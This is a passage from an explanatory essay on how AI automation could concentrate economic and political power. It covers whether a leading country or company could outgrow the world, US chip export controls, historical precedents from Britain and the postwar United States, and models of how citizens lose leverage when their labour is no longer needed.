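A majority that outgrew everyone else could later do the same to some of its own members. If 100 people each controlled 1% of world output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25, and so on. If people saw this coming, most might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

Davidson gives several reasons why this might not stop them. People stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. Countries might trust one another because they share an ideology such as democracy, or because AI helps them make promises they can't break. A single country has less to worry about, since its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. This last reason assumes the government stays stronger than the companies and people who own the digital workers.

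Overall, he concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-organised effort to stop others from copying its technology. He can see that effort coming from democratic allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If a country with 60% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it was far ahead, it would still own them when technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. But it might manage to claim only 60% of them, which would leave its share unchanged.

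### Export controls on chips

The United States already tries to keep some of its technology from a rival, China. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is low, about the equivalent of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

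Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. This requirement doesn't apply if an American company will use the chips.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, thinks the time between its major models could double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad, according to people close to the company. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leaders when it came out. If each new model arrived equally close behind, and nobody else released a better open one, the lag just before the next release would be about eight months with six months between models and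 14 months with a year between them. A 14-month lead is a serious advantage for a company selling AI. But even if a whole economy were 14 months behind an otherwise identical rival, and output doubled every year, the rival would be only 2.2 times as large.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made distillation harder. That is one reason Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Restrictions can slow followers down and also push them to use their chips more efficiently. The sources are anonymous, and both companies have an interest in how Washington sees the effects of its rules.

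American policy is still far from the general blockade in Davidson's argument. The November rule formally scrapped most of an earlier one from January 2025, including its controls on exporting the trained parameters of some AI models. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau that issued the new rule, says the United States wants the rest of the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* discusses whether AI will separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes a plan for American dominance through technology exports. A government that wanted to outgrow everyone would keep its best technology at home. The current policy looks more like an attempt to keep China behind while selling to almost everyone else.

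### A single company

Davidson thinks one company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate AI research might get far enough ahead to buy most of the world's chips, and might protect its lead by lobbying the government or even sabotaging its rivals. By then digital workers would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all the world's thinking work.

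It would also need factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, or four times the world's yearly output. At $1 trillion a year, buying half of that would take 200 years. The company would have to build capital that could quickly build more of itself. Davidson supposes that it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival catches up:

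$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Eight doublings would give only $256 trillion, so the company needs all nine, or one a month.

He himself estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that pace, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the calculation should start after AI has rapidly improved its own software, because the company would then have much better AI to design its factories. This makes monthly doubling more plausible, but it would still be very fast. In early 2025, the world's computing power for running AI was growing far faster than most kinds of physical capital, and even that took about nine months to double.

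The result also depends heavily on starting capital. A company that started with $250 billion and doubled its capital every month during a six-month lead would end up with $16 trillion, about 4% of what the rest of the world had.

A company has one advantage over a country in that it can refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up. But it would have to build its factories on some government's territory, and that government would notice that they could also make weapons. Companies have occasionally become powers in their own right, most famously the East India Company, but it did so in a very different way.

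### Britain's lead, 1750–1913

Britain in the Industrial Revolution is the best historical test of whether a productivity lead keeps growing. Its share of the world's manufactured goods rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Its share of the world's total output rose much less, because much of that output was still food. In the economic historian Angus Maddison's table, *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, it rises from 2.9% in 1700 to 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870, then falls to 8.3% in 1913.

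The historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much industry each country had per person, in figures that Macmillan reproduces. Britain's level in 1900 is 100.

| Country | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 21 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 52 | 85 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

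In 1860 Britain had three times as much industry per person as the United States and more than four times as much as Germany. By 1913 the United States had overtaken it and Germany was not far behind. Figures from Fordham University, which measure industry somewhat differently, show Britain's share of world industrial production falling from 31.8% in 1870 to 14.0% in 1913. Britain's total output more than doubled in those years, but other countries grew faster.

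Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until the 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run the new cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice, left for America anyway in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had similar machines working in Rhode Island. Davidson's commenters expect automated research to prevent this kind of leak, in which a worker leaves with the knowledge in his head.

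Davidson uses the same record to estimate that the United States could reach 70% of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give more than 100%, so he multiplies the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's instead. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and eight times it is 8 to 3, which would give the United States 73% of the total.

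The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. A large part of Britain's rise came before 1700, long before industrialization. From 1700 to its peak in 1870, the ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's grew only 3.4-fold, and the same growth would take the United States to 53% of world output. From 1820 to 1870 the ratio grew 1.8-fold, which would take the United States to 38%. Maddison's figures also correct for price differences between countries. With that correction, the United States' share today is about 15%, and even an eightfold rise in the ratio would take it only to 59%.

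Some of Britain's rise also came from its fast-growing population. This may support Davidson's argument, since a country with digital workers could increase its workforce much faster than Britain did. But Britain never reached a tenth of world output, so its record doesn't show that a leader in AI would probably pass half.

### What force added

In 1913 Britain produced 8% of the world's output but ruled nearly a quarter of its people. Industry helped by paying for the world's strongest navy and supplying the steamships and guns that helped small forces win wars far from home. But Britain began conquering India before it industrialized, when India was by far the larger manufacturer.

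In 1757 the East India Company, a London trading company, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,100 soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. It won largely because Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, had secretly agreed to change sides. In 1765 the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. In the mid-1700s, what is now India and Pakistan made about 13 times as many manufactured goods as Britain. Even in 1820, when the Company dominated most of India, Britain's economy was only about a third the size of India's.

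Historians explain the East India Company's conquest of India mainly by politics, money and armies. A book review for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Company's charter allowed it to wage war and that it could raise money by selling shares. It also arrived as the Mughal empire was breaking up into small competing states, and it benefited from recent European advances in warfare. Tirthankar Roy (2013), in *Rethinking the origins of British India*, emphasizes the taxes the Company could collect and its rivals' choices. Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, shows that the Company combined British methods with South Asian soldiers, animals and money.

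The Company therefore had a feedback loop, but it depended on conquest. Taxes from one province paid for the soldiers who took the next, which then paid taxes too. An AI company that expanded only by buying and building would have to grow without this loop.

The Company also lost its power to the government that had chartered it. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773 and ended its trading business in 1833. Although the Company ruled well over 100 million people by 1858, the Crown took over its territory that year, after a large rebellion.

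Productivity mattered more after that. British mills could sell cotton cloth for less than it cost Indian weavers to make it by hand, and South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% in 1750 to 1.7% in 1900. The United States and Germany also faced cheap British goods, but they put tariffs on them while their own factories grew. India's British rulers would not allow such tariffs, and treaties China signed after losing a war to Britain kept its tariffs low. Historians disagree about how much tariffs helped. Still, the countries that caught up were mostly ones that could choose their own policies, so force may have preserved a lead that Britain first gained through productivity.

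### The United States after 1945

The Second World War left the United States with a larger lead than Britain ever had. By Maddison's figures, it produced 27% of world output in 1950, up from 19% in 1913, partly because the war had ruined many of its competitors. Until 1949 it was also the only country with atomic bombs.

The United States used much of this lead to help its allies catch up. It paid for rebuilding in Europe, opened its markets and let its companies license their technology abroad. Between 1950 and 1973 American output grew 2.4-fold, Germany's 3.6-fold and Japan's 7.7-fold. The American share of world output fell to 22% and was still 22% in 1998. The country became much richer while its lead shrank, and it gained useful allies against the Soviet Union.

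The same period is a test of the coalition in Davidson's argument, because the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union produced 9.6% of world output in 1950 and 9.4% in 1973, but by 1998 the same territory produced only 3.4%. The coalition did outgrow its rival, but central planning and the Soviet Union's collapse explain far more of this than the export controls do. Secrecy also failed to keep the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union, which used spies to help develop its own and tested it four years after the Americans tested theirs.

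Since then, nuclear weapons have weakened the link between economic size and power over other countries. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't simply tell either of them what to do. A country with a much larger lead might eventually be able to afford defences that made their missiles useless, but until then it would still have to bargain with a small nuclear power, even if it produced 90% of world output.

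### Whether catch-up growth would end

Poorer countries have never caught up with richer ones automatically. The richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than 30 times as rich in 1950, according to *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014). Inequality among the world's people began to fall only recently, as China and India grew quickly.

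Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this catching up, for a reason the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave in 2021. Poor countries have many workers and few machines, so each new machine adds a lot of output. Suppose capital earns a third of income and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1. A country with a tenth as much capital per worker as a richer one then offers investors 4.6 times the return, if its technology and institutions are as good. The higher return attracts investment, so the poorer country grows faster.

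If machines need no workers, a shortage of machines no longer makes each one more valuable. Output is then roughly

Y = A × K

where K is capital and A is how much each unit of it produces. A machine earns the same return in both countries. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $20,000 and both save the same fraction of their income, both grow at the same rate. When the first reaches $2 million, the second reaches $200,000. The poorer country gets ten times richer without getting any closer.

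This would preserve the gap between them. The gap would widen only if the leader also saved more or had better technology, or if growth sped up as an economy got larger, as in Davidson's formula.

Low wages could also delay full automation in poorer countries. Suppose a robot replaces one worker and its yearly cost halves every three years. An employer who pays workers $50,000 a year would switch to robots about 12 years before one who pays $3,000. Workers in the poorer country would keep their jobs longer, but their economy would grow more slowly in the meantime.

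Poor countries could keep catching up under full automation because they usually lack good technology as well as capital, and they could still copy that technology. Full automation would also make copying more valuable. Suppose a leading country and a follower each save half their income, and capital earns 20% a year in the leader but only 10% in the follower because its machines are worse. Ignoring wear and tear, the leader grows by 10% a year and the follower by 5%, so the gap widens. If the follower copies the leader's machines, its income doubles at once, and so does its growth rate.

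Digital workers could also supply the skills that poor countries are short of. Training enough engineers and doctors takes decades, but a company in Malawi with electricity and a good internet connection could rent a digital engineer as easily as a company in London could. And as long as robots remain worse than people at physical work, countries with many young people would have workers that AI companies need.

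Foreign investment could also help poor countries with cheap land and low taxes, if owners moved their automated factories there. Trammell and Patel even suggest that the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world, whether or not it invented the AI. They make a partial exception for places rich in natural resources, such as the Gulf states, where American companies are building data centres because of the oil.

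However, a country that rented its digital workforce from abroad could lose it overnight. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely worst case in which the AI industry becomes so concentrated in the United States and China that it can cut off another country's access to essential software, much like a national strike. Running an open-weight model on its own chips would give a country some protection, but it would still have to get the chips.

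Factories that move to a poor country also don't make its people rich if foreigners own them. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel. Today a foreign factory pays wages to local workers. A fully automated one that earned $10 billion a year for owners abroad would add that much to the country's output, but at a 15% tax rate the country would keep only $1.5 billion. If countries competed for factories by cutting that tax, a poor country could catch up in output while its people's incomes fell further behind.

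## Political power that rests on being needed as a worker

A government that could fund itself by taxing automated factories would depend less on its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people have political influence partly because rulers depend on them for work, taxes and military service. Digital workers could do the work, taxes on the profits they generate could replace taxes on wages, and robots and drones could do much of what soldiers do. People could lose their influence without anyone planning it, if each company, ministry and army replaced them with machines simply because the machines did the job better.

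### What rulers need from the public

Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains a good deal of what governments do for people. Governments paid for schools partly because they wanted skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they wanted motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

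Workers can strike, but a strike costs an owner much less once machines can do their work. Refusing to pay taxes or join the army would likewise lose its force if the government didn't need people's money or service.

Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and other AI systems might then apply those laws in ways too complicated for voters to follow. Sharing out the gains through the state would raise people's incomes but could weaken their political position further. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative, but it has leverage over them if they live on its payments instead.

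Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a loop in which inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. In a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, they add that great inequality gives the rich more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent, and that sudden mass job losses could speed up the loop. The loop can also run the other way, with stronger democracy reducing inequality.

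Bell and Korinek's remedies include stronger unions and AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. These would work only while employers still wanted workers, since unions bargain by threatening to withhold labor. If jobs did disappear, Bell and Korinek would distribute income in other ways, and they warn against making people work to qualify for benefits.

The two arguments differ on whether sharing income widely would protect democracy. It should if inequality is what damages democracy. Kulveit and colleagues think people could be well off and still lose their influence, because the government would no longer need anything from them.

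### Sharing income to avoid a revolt

People with nothing to withhold may still be able to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built a model in which a rich elite shares income only when it has to, to prevent a revolt. In a simplified version,

concession = (1 − m) × output − workers' income

where m is the fraction of output that a revolt would destroy. Workers who revolt take everything that is left, and the elite gets nothing. If the formula gives a negative number, the elite concedes nothing.

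Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 30. If a revolt would destroy half of output and leave the workers with the other 50, the elite has to give them another 20 to keep the peace. If it would destroy 80%, the workers would get only 20, which is less than they already earn, so the elite can safely give them nothing extra.

Now suppose machines take over most jobs, and workers' income falls from 30 to 5 while output stays at 100. A revolt that destroyed 80% of output would be worth 20 to workers, which is more than their income of 5, so the elite has to concede 15. Workers are more dangerous because they have less to lose, but they still end up with 20, which is 10 less than before the machines arrived. If automation also doubled output, the elite would have to concede 35, and workers would end up with 40.

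Digital workers could also change how much a revolt destroys. A factory that needed no managers might keep running for whoever captured it, but if its owners could shut down the software from abroad, the rebels might gain very little.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites facing a revolt may give workers the vote, rather than just money, because the threat of revolt comes and goes, and the payments would stop when it passed. Suppose a revolt would be worth 50 a year to workers who earn 30. The elite can afford to pay them another 40, but will do so only in years when workers could revolt. If that is one year in ten, workers can expect an average of 34 a year in the long run, so they revolt while they have the chance. If they had the vote, they could tax the elite and receive 70 every year, so they would be better off not revolting.

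If workers could revolt in six years out of ten, they could expect an average of 54, and the payments would be enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a real democracy. German workers threatened the elite so regularly that they could trust the elite to keep paying. Workers in Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, got the vote.

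### Automated police

So far the example has assumed that every revolt succeeds. If a revolt succeeds only with probability p, and people who fail get nothing, then

concession = p × (1 − m) × output − workers' income

Suppose output is 100, workers earn 5 and a revolt would destroy half of output. If the revolt is certain to succeed, the elite has to concede 45. If cameras, AI that reads everyone's messages and armed drones cut the chance of success to 10%, the elite doesn't have to concede anything. Automation therefore gives workers more reason to revolt but makes a revolt less likely to succeed.

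A lot depends on whether wages fall before security forces are automated. Surveillance is mostly screen work, which AI already does well, but people still have to make arrests. If AI replaces office workers before robots can make arrests, there could be some years when a great many people have lost their jobs but governments still rely on human police officers and soldiers, many of whom have unemployed relatives.

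*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts purely for the owners of capital. The state can limit automation, share income through public services, or repress people. If it can only limit automation, it allows automation up to the point where total wages are highest. Rulers have occasionally done something similar. The Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who had found a cheap way to move heavy columns, but declined to use the method because he had to feed the poor.

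Once the state can also share or repress, it chooses whichever costs less. Sharing gets more expensive as machines take over more work, whereas repression costs roughly the same fraction of output whatever workers earn. Suppose that enough repression to make a revolt hopeless costs 25, and that an unopposed revolt would again destroy half of output. When workers earn 30, the elite can prevent a revolt by giving them another 20, so it shares. When they earn 5, it would have to give them another 45, so it represses.

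In the full model, an economy that keeps accumulating capital ends up with repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, capital owners eventually gain from supporting a coup. A repressive state then automates beyond the level that would maximise output, because this moves income from workers to owners.

The model may overstate how attractive repression is. It assumes that the rewards of a revolt grow in proportion to the owners' income. If people who already live comfortably wouldn't risk their lives to get rich, owners in a very productive economy could keep the peace by sharing a tiny fraction of its output. The model also treats all owners as one person who cares only about money. Real owners disagree with one another, and before the 2025 Davos summit 100 millionaires signed a letter asking for higher taxes,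 partly because they feared what would happen without them. But if AI made repression cheaper, a state might choose it even when it could afford to share.

### Riots, strikes and the vote

In 1830 English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing Riots. Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth linked the riots to the spread of these machines. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, presented an electoral reform to Parliament with the words "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect reformers.

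The machines had reduced the need for these labourers, yet the labourers probably had more influence on Parliament that year than at almost any time before. They gained little from it. After the reform, 813,000 people could vote and 23 million couldn't, and most farm labourers couldn't vote until 1884.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested how the threat of revolution affected voting rights in Europe from 1820 to 1938. Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so they used revolutions in other countries, which could alarm a government and encourage its opponents whatever was happening at home. One more revolution in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform, which would raise a 5% chance to about 8%. The link was stronger for countries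 that were close to the one in revolution or shared a language with it, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

This is good evidence that fear of revolt helped people get the vote. It is less informative about whether governments extended the vote because they needed people as workers. Strikes would be a more direct test. Kim (2007) linked them to voting reform in 12 Western European countries, but Aidt and Jensen report that this link doesn't hold up once they allow for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected all of them at once. They did find some evidence that wars led to voting reform, which fits the idea that governments had to offer soldiers something.

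Past labour shortages show that being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work or go elsewhere. Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff, in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* (2005), argued that American frontier states gave more people the vote partly to attract settlers. Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler, in *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021), found that German-speaking areas where the Black Death killed the most people, making workers scarcest, were more likely to develop inclusive political institutions. But landlords further east later responded to scarce labour by tightening serfdom so that peasants couldn't leave.

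Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, thinks the kind of worker that factories needed also affected whether owners accepted democracy. Early factories employed unskilled workers at low wages, and owners feared that a poor majority would vote to take their property. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Better-paid workers had less reason to vote for confiscation, so owners could accept democracy. By 1914 about a fifth of independent countries had competitive elections in which all men could vote, and after the First World War 42% did, though many of these democracies soon collapsed.

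In Acemoglu and Robinson's revolt model, inequality helps people get the vote by making them more rebellious, while in Boix's account it makes owners resist democracy. Both could be right at different levels of inequality, because an owner with much more to lose has more reason to fight. Boix's account is more worrying for a world of digital workers, in which people would own little and have no skills that owners needed. But he adds that richer countries have more room to compensate people, and digital workers would presumably make countries richer.

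Governments have also responded differently to similar protests. During the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, the government found new ways to compensate miners, whereas the Mexican state used force against miners who feared losing their jobs. Both countries needed miners, so economic need doesn't by itself explain how governments treat workers.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil. In rentier state theory, such a government can keep taxes low, buy the support of the groups that matter and ignore everyone else. If the theory is right, a government that relies on taxes from digital workers might do the same.

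Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2008), however, compared each country with its own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. They pointed out that most earlier studies had compared oil countries with other countries, which might differ from them in many other ways. Their 2011 version used data going back to 1800.

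Much of the dispute depends on which years are compared. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed with them about the period up to the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the biggest producers.

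Andersen and Ross think the change came from the nationalisations of the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so the governments of those countries didn't depend on it much. This explanation is convincing because the theory depends on who gets the money rather than how much oil is in the ground. It also suggests that digital workers would make a government independent of its people only if the government could collect a good part of what those workers earned.

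Andersen and Ross's finding is about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it doesn't apply to Norway, an apparent counterexample to the theory that had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. Norway has plenty of oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, which shows that a country with strong institutions can become rich from oil without losing them. But most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay high taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show that these institutions would survive if the government stopped needing its citizens.

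The Pacific island of Nauru came closer to that situation. After independence in 1968, its economy depended on phosphate, foreigners did most of the mining, Australia handled its defence, and nobody paid income tax. It still held elections, but it has only about 10,000 people, so its politicians know many of their voters personally. In Kuwait, which is much larger and also relies heavily on foreign workers, the emir dissolved the elected parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution.

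Losing political influence doesn't always mean losing income. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide citizens with health care and many public jobs. Kuwaitis also kept their benefits when they lost their parliament. Oil money seems to reduce people's say in government more than their standard of living, at least while it lasts.

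The Gulf states also show that work doesn't guarantee influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and have almost no political rights, because a government that can deport a striker and bring in a replacement doesn't need any particular worker.

### Pensioners

Pensioners are perhaps the best counterexample to the argument. Most do no paid work and are too old for military service, yet they keep their votes, and the government often treats them better than people with jobs. Between 2016 and 2020, Britain froze most working-age benefits, including those of many people with jobs, while raising the state pension by at least 2.5% a year.

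One explanation is that institutions can protect people who have no economic leverage. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians who need their votes have no reason to care whether they work. Carvalho writes that rich countries built their welfare states, including pensions, to prevent socialist revolutions. If so, pensions have outlasted their original purpose, since most of those countries stopped fearing revolution long ago.

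*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) argues that elites still share only as much as the threat of revolt requires, but its own figures are hard to reconcile with this. In 2019, inequality before taxes and benefits was almost the same in the United States (0.505) and Finland (0.512), on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (complete inequality). After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Some of this gap comes from how the figures treat pensions, but voters, parties and unions are a more likely reason for the rest than a greater fear of revolution among rich Finns.

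The other explanation is that workers defend pensioners. Most workers expect to grow old, and many have parents who would need their help without a pension. Workers also regard pensions as earned. They still have plenty of leverage, so a government that abolished pensions would have to deal with their opposition as well as that of pensioners.

People whose disabilities have always kept them from working are a harder test, because most workers don't expect to join them. In rich democracies, they also keep their benefits and usually their votes. But any worker might have an accident or a disabled child, so even this group has allies who work.

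Pensioners therefore show that a person can do without economic leverage, but not that a whole population can. Under full automation everyone would be in their position, and there would be no workers left to defend them. People would still have votes, but those votes would count only if a president who lost an election left office. Today that depends on soldiers, officials and judges who would refuse to help the loser stay. The country might be safe with hardly anyone in paid work if people still held those jobs, and in much more danger if most people were employed but machines ran the army and civil service on orders from one office.

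### Promises made too late

If owners promise today to share their income once machines have taken over the work, they may later have no reason to keep the promise. Suppose a revolt today would certainly succeed and would be worth 50 to workers who earn 30, so they can demand another 20. Ten years later they earn 5, and automated police have cut the chance of success to 10%. A revolt is then worth no more to them than their wages, so they can demand nothing extra. An owner who had promised them 45 a year could stop paying without risking a revolt.

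*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* similarly objects to AI companies' offers to share their gains, since people have usually had to force the powerful to accept such bargains. Carvalho fears that once elites no longer depend on other people, they will have no incentive to support a basic income and may undo earlier reforms such as public education. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

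People's willingness to revolt may also fade. Ova calculates that a sharp fall in living standards makes a revolt possible for only about four to nine years, because people get used to being poorer. He bases this on research into how quickly happiness recovers, in which people get used to half of a loss in 1.4 to 3.1 years. That is weak evidence about revolutions, but even nine years may not be long compared with the time it takes to agree on a new constitution or tax system.

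Passing a law early doesn't guarantee that it will last. France gave all men the vote after the 1848 revolution and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, but in *Theory of Political Transitions* they note that many Latin American coups specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

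Voting rights don't guarantee that income will be shared generously either. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that becoming a democracy doesn't reliably reduce inequality and sometimes increases it. So people who want a share of what digital workers earn would be safer with a specific tax or fund already in operation than with the vote alone.

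An early law is still worth more than a later promise, because someone who wants to break the law needs other people's help. Officials have to stop the payments, judges have to allow it, and police have to deal with the protests. Each of them can refuse, as the KGB unit did in 1991. If digital workers held those jobs and obeyed whoever was in charge, a single order might be enough to break the law.

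People with jobs have the most leverage now, but they have little reason to use it while they are still being paid. Once they lose their jobs, they may badly want a share of the owners' income and have no way to demand it.

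## How money and government dependence become political influence

Owners of digital workers could get their way without abolishing elections, by paying for campaigns, lobbying officials, buying newspapers, threatening to invest elsewhere, or selling the government something it can't do without. Researchers have studied most of these methods for decades, mainly in the United States, and many of the effects they find are smaller than donors or their critics suppose.

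The best-known study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), measures policy outcomes, whatever the method of influence. It checked whether 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. A change happened 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent Americans favoured it, and 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Interest groups also had substantial influence. After Gilens and Page controlled for affluent Americans' views and interest groups' positions, the views of middle-income Americans made almost no difference.

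But affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir tested the original method on simulated data and found it could badly underestimate the middle's influence. But Gilens had reported in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that policy followed the affluent when the two groups' support for a change differed by more than 10 percentage points. The affluent probably have more influence, but researchers dispute how much more.

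"Affluent" here means an income of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so the study is better evidence about well-paid professionals than about billionaires. The agreement between the groups might also not last. A dentist and a clerk both live mainly on their pay. If one lived on shares in AI companies and the other on government payments, they would probably disagree about taxes far more often.

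### Campaign money

Candidates who spend more usually win, partly because donors like to back winners. To separate the effect of spending from the candidates' own appeal, Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) studied House races in which the same two people had faced each other before. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, won a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

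Experiments support the same conclusion. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, most of which sent canvassers, letters or calls to some randomly chosen voters and not to others. Its best estimate of how much this contact changed whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Persuasion sometimes worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

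A study of a change in the law found a somewhat larger effect. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision ended bans on independent election spending by companies and unions in about half the states. *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams, compared those states with the rest and found that Republicans became about 4 percentage points more likely to win state House races where the bans ended. That could decide who controls a closely divided legislature.

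Donations to members of Congress seem to buy access more reliably than votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere et al., 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of how legislators vote, and in three-quarters of them donations had no clear effect. But when Kalla and Broockman helped a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if their office was told that the visitors were donors.

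None of these studies would detect a legislator who votes the way a rich committee wants so that it won't spend money against her. Much of the money's influence may come from this fear, which depends on the committee's reputation for winning.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry modelled its political spending on Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies. (Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.) Fairshake's spokesman claimed that it backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

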